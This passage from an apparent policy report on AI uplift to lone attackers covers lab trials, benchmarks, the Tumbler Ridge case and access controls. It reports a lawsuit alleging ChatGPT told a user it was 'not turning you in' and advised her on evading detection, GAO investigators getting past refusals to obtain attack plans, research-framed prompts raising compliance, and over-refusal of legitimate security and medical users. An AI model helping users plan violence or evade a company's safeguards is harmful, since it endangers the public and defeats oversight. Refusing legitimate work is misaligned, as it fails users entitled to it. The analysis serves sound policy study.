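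Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. They had no teacher and 39 four-hour sessions, about a month of full-time work. The tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. Participants first had to learn to measure tiny volumes of liquid. The three central tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

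The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' additional safety filters turned off. For most of the trial, the best available models were Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. GPT-5 became available six weeks in, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end.

Four people in the AI group completed all three central tasks (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). AI users did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. AI users also got further in nearly every task. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached that step. Across all the tasks, they estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 (AI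 makes success less likely) to 2.62.

The trial could not reliably detect a moderate benefit. Active Site had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but far fewer did. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so its finding of no significant difference is weak evidence that AI made no difference.

The trial does provide evidence against a very large effect. A standard calculation from the two completion rates puts the effect between about minus 10 and plus 7 percentage points, which excludes the 10-point gain in Righetti's first test. If AI multiplied the number of capable STEM graduates by 1.4, the trial's estimate for a typical task, Righetti's baseline of 200,000 would rise to 280,000, not the 2.2 million in his AI scenario.

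Forecasters had expected AI to help more than it did. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results came out. They predicted completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. This is a reason to be cautious about AI risk estimates that rely on the judgement of such panels, including the one that reviewed Righetti's model.

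### What held the novices back

Part of the explanation is that written advice is a poor way to teach manual work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users came to see AI as less helpful, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped. Those who used AI most were no more successful at growing cells than those who used it least.

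But some of the failures came from poor planning rather than poor manual skill. In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set and the right way to join them, which is work that can be done on a computer. This was the only task in which the AI group had the lower success rate. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as having made the right choice because the materials they requested included the right pieces, but many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones.

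According to the notebooks, only 29 people used a combination and a method that could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, a rate of 41%, compared with 21% based on the original count. The 41% may be too high for novices in general, because people who choose correctly are probably also more careful at the bench. Even so, the models' mistakes seem to have lowered the group's success rate considerably, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of them. The newer models also handle badly worded questions better, which novices tend to ask.

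Companies have since replaced all the models in the trial several times, so its result may not apply to current models. What the companies say about risk has changed too. In December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm, according to Transformer. In Google's and Anthropic's own exercises early in 2026, however, models still generally made experts faster and confused novices, partly by flattering them and leaving out detail. No published trial has yet repeated Active Site's experiment with the models of late 2026.

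Repeating the trial would still not show how well such trials predict what a malicious person could do. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to find, and paid participants to attend. It also barred them from studying at home or asking anyone for help, both of which an attacker could do. One of the trial's researchers writes in GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real effect. He would like a new trial about every six months, and thinks the main obstacle is finding people able to run them, not the cost.

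People with some training may be a bigger concern than complete beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that someone with basic university biology may gain more from AI, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) think that even beginners are closer to being able to misuse biology than people assume, since the simplest methods need only basic laboratory skills. They work at SecureBio, which exists to prevent engineered pandemics, so they probably look hard for this risk. Active Site's finding that 55% of beginners learned to grow cells from the internet in a few weeks gives their view some support, because experts had thought the skill required a teacher.

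### Four attack plans in under twelve hours

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested whether chatbots could plan attacks. In spring 2026, its investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, reports that all four produced feasible plans, each in less than 12 hours. Two plans were for a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and two were for an attack on the electrical grid. They included targets, timing and methods.

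The platforms' safeguards responded every time by refusing, removing text or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them with well-known techniques. They then checked the attack plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a fire department's bomb squad, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). The companies told GAO that they had since improved their models and safeguards.

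GAO found nothing new in the information itself but was impressed by the speed, because work that would otherwise take weeks or months took hours. That comparison appears to be an estimate, since GAO describes no second team planning the same attacks without AI. The test therefore did not measure uplift as defined at the start of this section. The testers were also professional investigators rather than typical novices, and GAO notes that the time needed depends on the user's experience.

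It was also a very small test. GAO randomly assigned the platforms to the two scenarios and ran each platform once. Even if such attempts worked only 75% of the time, all four would succeed in nearly a third of such tests. One run per platform cannot show which platform is safer, and GAO did not publish which platform produced which plan. The test does show that a competent, persistent person could get a usable plan from the most popular AI services in a day, despite the safeguards of the time.

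### What a third of responses means

Tech Against Terrorism tested many more models, though less deeply. Its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, published in July 2026, used almost 2,500 prompts across 27 models, or about 92 per model if they were divided evenly. Each prompt was a single question with no follow-up. About a third of the responses gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds, and 57% were full refusals. In 15%, the model warned against the request and then fulfilled it.

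The benchmark's figure of about a third is a share of responses, not of models, and it hides large differences between models. Two models whose safety training had been deliberately removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Leaving them out would lower the overall share to no less than 28%, so they don't explain the result. Only four of the 27 models were closed, the kind that their makers run on their own servers and that most people use, so the average is a poor guide to what a typical user would get. Anthropic's Claude was among the safest.

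Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives or acquiring guns, the weapons a lone attacker is more likely to use. Changing only the stated reason for a request, from an openly harmful one to research, raised compliance from 17% to 42%.

Tech Against Terrorism calls its figures a conservative floor, because a real attacker would ask again after a refusal and the test covered only 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on its list. The figures are a floor for how readily models answer, but it is less clear that they are a floor for how much the answers help, because nobody in the test had to use them. Accurate information is only one part of planning an attack, and an attacker would still have to carry out the plan.

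An update in October covered more than 130 models, and three in five of them failed. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that a model fails if it gives one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, or scores below 90 out of 100. A model that fully answers only 1% of such questions has a 63% chance of failing a test that includes 100 of them. Failing a model for a single answer makes sense if one good answer is enough to do harm, but it means that a model that nearly always refuses can still fail.

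### More attackers, more attempts or bigger targets

No one has published a trial of this kind for hacking in which people attack real victims. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built a model instead, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Murray and several co-authors work at SaferAI, a research organisation, and the others at Cisco, RAND, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere. For each of nine kinds of cyberattack, they multiply estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. They do this for a world with little or no AI and again for one with AI.

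The table uses invented numbers to show why it is worth separating the four.

| | Attackers | Attempts each, per year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Total yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 10 | 5% | $100,000 | $5 million |
| More attackers | 200 | 10 | 5% | $100,000 | $10 million |
| More attempts | 100 | 20 | 5% | $100,000 | $10 million |
| Better attacks | 100 | 10 | 10% | $100,000 | $10 million |
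| Bigger targets | 100 | 10 | 5% | $200,000 | $10 million |
| All four | 200 | 20 | 10% | $200,000 | $80 million |

The middle four rows have the same total but call for different responses. If AI doubles the number of attackers, police have twice as many people to find, and each arrest prevents $50,000 of losses a year, as before. If the same 100 people attack twice as often, each arrest prevents $100,000. If attackers choose bigger targets, it becomes more urgent to defend large companies, which have thought themselves too well protected for amateurs to attack. The gains multiply, so in the last row, where AI doubles each quantity, losses rise sixteenfold.

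Murray and colleagues estimate that in seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 had raised the total risk and better AI would raise it further. None of the four quantities alone accounted for most of the increase. They grade attackers on a five-step scale, from amateurs to the top operations of capable states, and find no consistent pattern in which end gained more. CrowdStrike's claim that attackers in the middle gain most may therefore hold only for some kinds of attack.

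These results are based on judgement rather than counts of attacks. Nine security experts estimated how much AI would change one scenario, based on models' scores on two hacking tests. For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues had AI models play the experts. The simulated experts largely agreed with the human ones about chances of success, but tended to give lower figures for the other three quantities. The human experts also disagreed among themselves far more about those three than about chances of success. The number of new people AI would turn into attackers, which matters to anyone worried about small actors, is therefore among the estimates the experts are least sure of. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

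### Where do attacks fail?

One interpretation is that a lack of information never held attackers back. GAO found nothing in the four plans that wasn't already public. In Active Site's trial, half of the beginners grew cells with only the internet to help them, and almost nobody in either group finished the whole sequence.

The other reading is based on attacks that failed or did much less harm than they might have. In Transformer's account, Aum Shinrikyo had made enough nerve agent to kill hundreds of people or more on the Tokyo subway, but hadn't worked out how and where to release it. David Manheim, founder of a research organisation concerned with long-term risks, cites the case to show that planning can fail after the chemistry has succeeded. Jasper Götting of SecureBio adds that this operational side is less well understood, and most tests of AI and biological weapons concentrate on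 the laboratory. If poor planning is a common reason for failure, the modest help that GAO's investigators got could matter a great deal, because today's AI is strong at planning.

The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different steps of an attack. Suppose a project has three steps, and a beginner has a 50% chance of getting the plan right, a 10% chance of doing the laboratory work and a 50% chance of delivering the result. He succeeds 2.5% of the time. If AI raises the first and last steps to 90%, he succeeds 8.1% of the time, more than three times as often, so the sceptics' opponents are right that AI can help him substantially. But the sceptics are right that this help has a limit, because even with perfect planning and delivery he would succeed only 10% of the time unless something also improved the laboratory step.

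The ceiling on how much AI can help differs from one kind of attack to another. A stabbing has few steps that AI could improve. An intrusion into a computer network consists almost entirely of steps that AI can help with or carry out, so there may be no ceiling. This is consistent with the clearest cases of individuals achieving more with AI, which come from hacking. Biology lies in between, and the reanalysis of Active Site's trial suggests that its ceiling is higher than the headline result implied. Some of what looked like a lack of manual skill was bad advice, and the advice has improved.

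## Can an AI company recognise a dangerous user, and should it tell the police?

A person who plans an attack with a chatbot's help leaves a record of the plan with the company that runs the chatbot. The company may therefore be able to spot the attacker before the police or even the attacker's family do. OpenAI spotted one future attacker in June 2025. It closed her account but did not tell the police, and eight months later she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada.

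### What happened before Tumbler Ridge

Much of the undisputed record comes from OpenAI. O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, described the events in a letter to Canada's AI minister sixteen days after the shooting. An automated system had flagged the ChatGPT account of a user, then 17, and staff reviewed whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to the police. They found no "credible and imminent planning", the test for a referral, so the company banned her but did not refer her.

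Mother Jones (2026) reports that she had described scenarios involving gun violence, and that staff debated notifying the police before company leaders decided against it. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* reports that roughly a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the Canadian police. Edelson is a law firm on the plaintiffs' side, and its post relies on the Wall Street Journal.

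She also used a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who come back, but it missed her. The company found the account only after her name became public. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI contacted RCMP about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account after attack* (2026) reports that the RCMP, Canada's federal police, confirmed that OpenAI had contacted its investigators after the shooting.

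On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to her former school, where she killed an educational assistant, five pupils aged 12 and 13, and herself.

### What the lawsuits allege

In an early case, the mother of a girl badly injured in the Tumbler Ridge shooting sued OpenAI in British Columbia in March (Patriquin (2026), *Mother of 12-year-old Tumbler Ridge shooting victim sues OpenAI*). In April, victims' families filed seven suits in San Francisco, accusing OpenAI of negligence and supplying a dangerously defective product (Michigan Public (2026)). Thirty more plaintiffs joined in September, bringing the total to 37 claims (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits because it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian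 Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)).

The province itself sued later that month, seeking damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), a blog post based on the Guardian's reporting. The province alleges that safety staff recommended calling the police and that leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, overruled them. OpenAI has confirmed that it decided against a referral, but Altman's personal involvement is still an allegation, based on what whistleblowers told the Wall Street Journal.

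On 8 December the husband of the murdered educational assistant filed an amended complaint. According to The Canadian Press' *ChatGPT wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter, lawsuit alleges* (2026), he alleges that ChatGPT wrote a series of stories in which the user shot people, and that when she mentioned planning to attack a real shopping mall, it replied that it was "not turning you in". AP's *ChatGPT helped Canada school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026) reports that in chat logs quoted in the filing, she told ChatGPT about the ban and it advised her on how to avoid detection in future.

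Two days earlier, OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits. It accepts that her messages included violent content but argues that the plaintiffs quote selectively. It says that in the full record of one quoted conversation, ChatGPT refused to engage and urged her "to get help immediately". It also says that none of her messages mentioned the school or any of the plaintiffs.

Both sides' quotations could be accurate, because a chatbot can refuse in one conversation and go along with the user in another. Outsiders cannot check without the full logs. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports the complaint of British Columbia's attorney general that the company would not give them to the province. (O'Leary writes that it did give the second account to the police.)

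### What OpenAI and governments changed

OpenAI no longer requires a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before it can refer them to the police, and O'Leary wrote that the company would now refer the account it banned in June 2025. She also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of how sensitive the automated system should be. Altman apologised publicly, but the province alleges that OpenAI never delivered the promised reforms, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

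O'Leary dates the work on the new criteria to "several months" before her letter, so it probably began before the shooting. She does not mention rechecking the accounts that OpenAI had already banned for violence under the old criteria. That would have taken fairly little work, because the company had already picked those accounts out from hundreds of millions.

Canada's federal government threatened to legislate unless OpenAI made changes, and reconvened a panel on online harms (The Logic). British Columbia's chief coroner ordered an inquest. JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that the inquest will examine the role of AI, as well as whether state systems failed, how the attacker got her weapons, and what mental health care is available in remote areas.

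On 16 February, the British government proposed to bring all chatbots under its online safety law, after people had used Elon Musk's chatbot Grok to make sexualised deepfakes (DW's *UK targets all AI chatbots after Grok uproar*, 2026). News of OpenAI's ban on the Tumbler Ridge attacker came out days later, so it did not prompt the proposal. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the regulator, Ofcom, had admitted that it lacked the power to act against Grok. Companies that break the law can face penalties of up to 10% of global revenue. Further proposed amendments would make companies assess a chatbot's risks before release, with prison sentences of up to five years for breaches (RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*). These measures mainly cover what chatbots produce, so a company could comply with them and still not know when to report a user.

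### A million false alarms

A company has to pick out accounts like the Tumbler Ridge one from those of everyone else who writes about violence, which is harder than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that people write about violence for fictional, historical, political and personal reasons.

Suppose 1,000 of a service's billion users are planning violence, and a detector catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. The detector would flag 990 planners and about a million harmless people, so only about one in a thousand flagged people would be planning violence.

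A detector that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless users would be very good. In the survey by Clemmow and colleagues, 12.8% of respondents had expressed a desire to hurt others. A billion similar users would include 128 million such people, and to stay within the 0.1% rate, the detector would have to avoid flagging more than 99% of them. The 0.1% also has to be a rate per person. If the detector instead wrongly flagged 0.1% of conversations, and everyone had 100 conversations a year, it would flag 9.5% of harmless users at least once, or about 95 million people.

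Human review can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose reviewers forward 90% of the planners and 1% of the harmless people they see. Suppose also that half of the planners and 1% of the harmless people have a police record involving violence or weapons, which can serve as a second signal.

| Stage | Planners left | Harmless people left | Chance that a person left is a planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 0.0001% |
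| Flagged by the detector | 990 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Passed on by reviewers | 891 | 10,000 | 8% |
| Also have a police record | 446 | 100 | 82% |

A company could afford to have people read the flagged conversations, since a million of them at ten minutes each would keep about 100 reviewers busy for a year. Judging them accurately would be harder, because the reviewers would read the same words that misled the detector, and a novelist's realistic murder plot can mislead them too. If they wrongly passed on 10% of harmless people instead of 1%, they would report 100,000 harmless people to the police along with the 891 planners.

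A police record is more useful as a second signal because it comes from a different source, but the company can't see it. The company would have to give the police about 10,900 names to check before visiting anyone. The police would then visit about 100 harmless people instead of 10,000, though they would still have received the names of all 10,000. They would also pass over 445 planners who had no record, and the Las Vegas bomber would have been one of them.

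The Guardian's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reports that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, contacted police around the world more than 800 times in 2025 about possible school attacks. The figure gives some idea of how many referrals a large company makes, but it covers only one kind of violence and does not show how many of the threats were real.

### What the company knows and what friends know

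The studies of lone actors found that relatives and friends are usually the first to notice that something is wrong. They know whether the person owns a gun, has just lost his job, or says alarming things every week. They can also sit down with him, call a doctor or lock the guns away. An AI company has no such relationship with a user, and may not know who he is or whether anything he types is true.

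On the other hand, some of a user's planning would now go through a chatbot, so the company may see plans that he hides from his family. Most of the lone attackers the FBI studied seem to have hidden theirs.

The police and OpenAI each held part of the evidence about the Tumbler Ridge attacker. The police had been to her home several times over her mental health, most recently in the spring of 2025. They had also seized guns there and later returned them to their owner, though it is disputed whether she used any of them in the attack. OpenAI flagged her account that June. Many harmless people have had mental health crises, and many write violent stories, but far fewer fit both descriptions and live in a house where police have seized guns. The best argument for a referral in this case is that the police already knew about her mental health history and the guns.

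A friend may have known more than either. In October 2026 American prosecutors charged a 30-year-old man with conspiracy. They allege that he discussed the preparations with her in private messages from November 2025 and agreed to broadcast the attack. They also allege that she told him her target might be her old school, and that he tried at some point to talk her out of the attack but never contacted the police. OpenAI says it did not know about the school.

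It is unclear what the police would have done with a referral from OpenAI. A tip about violent conversations with a chatbot might have led only to a file that was later closed, as years of more direct warnings did in Southport.

### When should a company call the police?

OpenAI's old test required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as Edelson quotes it. This kind of test keeps referrals rare, and police have the best reason to turn up uninvited when someone is about to be hurt. But people who plan violence for months pose an imminent risk only near the end. The preparations that prosecutors describe began in November, so OpenAI may have applied its test correctly in June 2025, in which case the test itself was at fault.

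Requiring imminent danger before telling the police also works badly if the company bans people at the first serious sign. OpenAI stopped watching the account it knew about long before the attack was imminent, and it did not recognise her on her other account. A company that waits for imminent danger needs to keep track of the user in the meantime. It could leave the account open under close review, but then it has to be sure that the chatbot won't help the user.

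A lower threshold, such as OpenAI's new one, would have caught her, but it would also lead to more wrongful visits. In the illustration, the police would make about 11 wrongful visits for each planner they visited, after human review. Some planners would never attack, and a visit would not stop all of those who would. If one in ten visits to planners prevented an attack, the police would make about 110 wrongful visits for each attack prevented. Many people would accept that to stop a school shooting, but not to stop a fist fight. Whether the visits are acceptable also depends on how the police carry them out. A phone call from a trained officer does little harm to a harmless person, while armed police at the door of someone in a mental health crisis can do a great deal.

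A legal duty to report would remove the company's choice about whether to tell the police. The usual model is the therapist's duty to warn, which comes from a California case. In 1969 a university student told a psychologist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police questioned him and let him go, nobody warned her, and he killed her. In 1976 the state's Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. California later narrowed the duty by statute to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. Canada's Supreme Court used a similar test in 1999, when it let a psychiatrist disclose a confidential report because the danger to an identifiable group was clear, serious and imminent.

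Copying this duty might not have changed the outcome in Tumbler Ridge. If OpenAI is right that the attacker never mentioned the school or any of the plaintiffs, OpenAI had no identifiable victim there to warn. The mall she allegedly named might count as a target, but a court would have to decide whether its visitors are an identifiable group.

A therapist also knows all of their patients, perhaps a few dozen people, whereas an AI company may have a billion users it doesn't know. If the law made the company liable only for what it knew, it could limit its liability by not looking for dangerous users. Much of the plaintiffs' case against OpenAI came from its detector, and a company without one would have had no warnings to overlook. If the law also covered what the company should have known, the legally safest choice would be to report every doubtful case to the police.

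In a 2014 comparison of American states, the economist Griffin Edwards estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn about dangerous patients raised homicides by about 5%, perhaps because patients stopped confiding in therapists or therapists avoided such patients. This is one study, and therapy differs from using a chatbot, but users might also stop confiding in a chatbot that could report them.

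*People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* (Al-Sibai) describes the anger in 2025 when OpenAI disclosed that its staff could tell the police about users who threatened others. OpenAI said at the time that it would not refer people who talked about harming themselves, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private (TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*). Many lone attackers had been suicidal, so these two groups overlap. But referring everyone who mentions suicide would send police to a huge number of people who are no danger to anyone else.

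Reporting could also push planners to open-weight models, where the companies can't see them. Harmless users have less reason to leave, so the false alarms would remain. If half of the planners in the illustration left, reviewers would refer about 446 planners and still 10,000 harmless people, and the share of planners among referrals would fall from 8% to 4%.

It is unknown how many dangerous users would leave an AI service if they knew it reported people to the police. The Tumbler Ridge attacker went back to ChatGPT after her ban, and the Las Vegas bomber did not disguise his questions. People like them might stay even if they had heard about the reporting, but more careful planners probably would leave.

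The Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026) wants companies first to publish their standards for referring users to the police and, every year, the number of users they report. If those standards turned out to be too strict, the government could then set uniform ones that balance safety and privacy better. The numbers would be more useful if police also reported how many referrals led to an arrest, a search or an offer of help. Without that, nobody can tell whether a company's reviewers are closer to the 1% error rate in the table or to the 10% that would overwhelm the police.

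### Offering help instead

Companies have options besides refusals, bans and calls to the police. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism, recommends procedures for passing worrying cases up internally, ways to calm a conversation and refer the user to support when the danger is not imminent, and clear rules for reporting the most serious cases. It also suggests testing chatbots, under human supervision, to steer users towards help, provided that independent researchers evaluate the results.

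Part of their case is that chatbots often fail to calm people down. They collected about 1,800 responses from ten systems to antisemitic, misogynistic and anti-migrant prompts. Gab.ai's chatbot Arya gave high-risk answers 162 times out of 180. Among mainstream systems, only one response in 30 was high-risk, and more than half clearly challenged or redirected the user. But the mainstream systems' average risk score rose from 1.6 to 2.1 on a five-point scale as conversations went on, and their responses did not become noticeably firmer when the prompts moved closer to violence. Claude was the only model that consistently de-escalated. The researchers wrote the prompts themselves, so the results don't show whether the systems radicalise anyone.

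A mistaken offer of help does much less harm than a mistaken call to the police. A harmless person can ignore an unwanted offer, so a company could make one to everyone the detector flags, even though only one in a thousand is a planner. Having someone to talk to might make the few planners see their present life as more worth keeping.

Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026) describes a tool in development in New Zealand that would direct ChatGPT users with violent extremist tendencies to support from people and a chatbot. No one knows yet whether it will work, and people set on violence may be the least likely to accept help. The human support would also need a lot of staff. If 2% of the million flagged users in the illustration accepted, 20,000 people would need someone to talk to, and only about 20 of them would be planning violence.

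## Which limits on access to AI stop which people?

An AI company that can't identify its dangerous users can still limit what any user gets from its models. The right limits depend on who the company expects to misuse the models. The largest developers address this in safety frameworks, which describe the abilities that would make a model need extra protection.

### The attackers the companies plan for

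The leading companies describe the low-skilled attacker in similar terms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) refers to "low to medium resourced actors". Most of these people would fall into Righetti's group of 20 million STEM graduates. The 200 million others in his model account for about a fifth of expected attempts with AI. But an AI system that could help them could almost certainly help a graduate too, so companies that plan for graduates should introduce protections early enough.

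It is less clear how many novices a model has to help. A critic writes in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI's threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Among Righetti's 20 million graduates, 0.01% is 2,000 people.

The AI companies' frameworks focus on very large harms. OpenAI's covers events that kill or badly injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's entry for low-skilled attackers covers chemical and biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Google gives no figure for "severe" harm, but in April 2026 it added a lower level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks whose harm would be "significant but not severe".

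Lone actors have rarely caused harm on the scale that OpenAI's safety framework covers. The 52 attackers in the FBI's study together killed or injured 1,240 people over more than four decades. AI companies have rules against helping with a shooting or bombing, and their models often refuse. But their safety frameworks would not require extra protections before the release of a new model that made ordinary bombings deadlier.

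In Breaking Defense, Brobst proposes that AI companies hire specialists in terrorism and conventional weapons, and consider how likely an attack is as well as how bad it would be. He also wants them to help the police identify suspicious accounts even when the user has broken no rule, and to restrict help with weapons manuals and replacement parts.

Whether conventional weapons deserve equal attention depends on how many people would try to start an epidemic. Suppose terrorists kill 8,000 people a year with guns and bombs, and AI makes their attacks 10% deadlier, adding 800 deaths a year. Righetti's median estimates imply about 12,000 extra deaths a year from epidemics. But if people are forty times less willing to try, as the average in his appendix implies, the epidemic figure falls to about 300, and Brobst has the better argument.

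### Refusals, monitoring and bans

Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests and add separate filters that check inputs and outputs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in the company's tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get around its models' hacking safeguards, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

One such attempt therefore has an 8.5% chance of success with Astra, down from 41% with the older model. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 59% with Astra and over 99% with the older model. Real attempts resemble one another, so the true ten-attempt figures are probably lower, and OpenAI has other filters behind the model. Still, refusals work much better against someone who gives up than against someone who keeps trying.

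Stricter filters also block more harmless people. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that when Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent risky questions about hacking and biology to a weaker model. Anthropic estimated that this happened in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Two months after the release, the company changed the biology filter and cut the number of switches to the weaker model by about 85%, as described in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Many of the redirected questions had been about things like symptoms and laboratory results, though these users still got an answer from the weaker model.

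Monitoring can catch people who keep trying, because repeated attempts leave a pattern. Forrester reports that Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as high-risk. This handles false alarms better than a ban does, because a wrongly flagged novelist loses some answers but keeps the account. It also lets the company keep sight of someone who is planning an attack, whereas OpenAI lost sight of the Tumbler Ridge attacker after banning them.

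### Identity checks and vetted access

An identity check ties an account to a person, which makes a ban harder to evade and punishment more likely. It should therefore help deter a criminal who expects to attack again, unless he can buy a false identity. It does little to stop someone like the Las Vegas bomber, who asked his questions without disguise and meant to die.

Companies mostly use identity checks to decide who gets their strongest tools. OpenAI's programme for security specialists, Daybreak, has a lower tier called Blue and a higher one called Red. OpenAI says an individual who wants Blue must be an adult with a paid account, prove their identity and sign in with a physical security key. The key makes it harder for a hacker to take over an approved account. Individuals cannot apply for Red, which is for approved organisations.

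The tiers differ a great deal. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models carried out advanced hacking requests in an internal test:

| Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary user | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red | 95.0% |

Someone who lied to get into Blue would gain almost nothing on these requests, although Blue removes some filters that interfere with more routine security work.

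Anthropic similarly offers Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 with some safeguards removed. Forrester says it is available to selected security partners, the American government and approved biologists. Anthropic first described this kind of vetting in 2024, when it planned to judge applicants by their trustworthiness and the benefits of their work (Anthropic, 2026).

Vetting works mainly by reducing the number of people who could misuse a model. Suppose a programme admits 10,000 trained biologists. At the rates for PhDs in Righetti's AI scenario, there would be about one attempt to start an epidemic every 830 years by a member able to make the virus. If the same model were open to his 20 million STEM graduates, there would be one by a capable graduate about every eight years. But vetting can't remove the danger entirely, because a vetted expert may be the attacker. Bruce Ivins, who probably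 sent the anthrax letters, was a biodefence researcher, and any such programme would likely have accepted him.

Vetting also excludes some honest people. A consultant who works alone can't get Red, even for good reasons. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models were frequently refusing requests from many security specialists.

### Later release and missing training data

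A company can also hold a model back. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) reported that the company could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the highest hacking level in its framework. At that level, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security rules, strengthened its safeguards and released the model on 3 September.

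The delay was short and applied to everyone. Access to the advanced hacking abilities took longer. OpenAI first gave them to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to Blue, but in November Blue users still had the same safeguards on Astra as everyone else.

A more lasting method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with cyberattack material for Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor had scored only 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement between the two models. It probably lost so little because much of hacking is ordinary programming, which no company wants to remove.

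Filtering training data may suit biology better, because more of the danger lies in particular facts. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of small models. The models resisted long attempts to teach them the missing material afterwards, and their other abilities did not suffer. But they could still use the information if someone included it in a question, so the filter does not stop a person who already has the right documents.

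### Which measure stops whom

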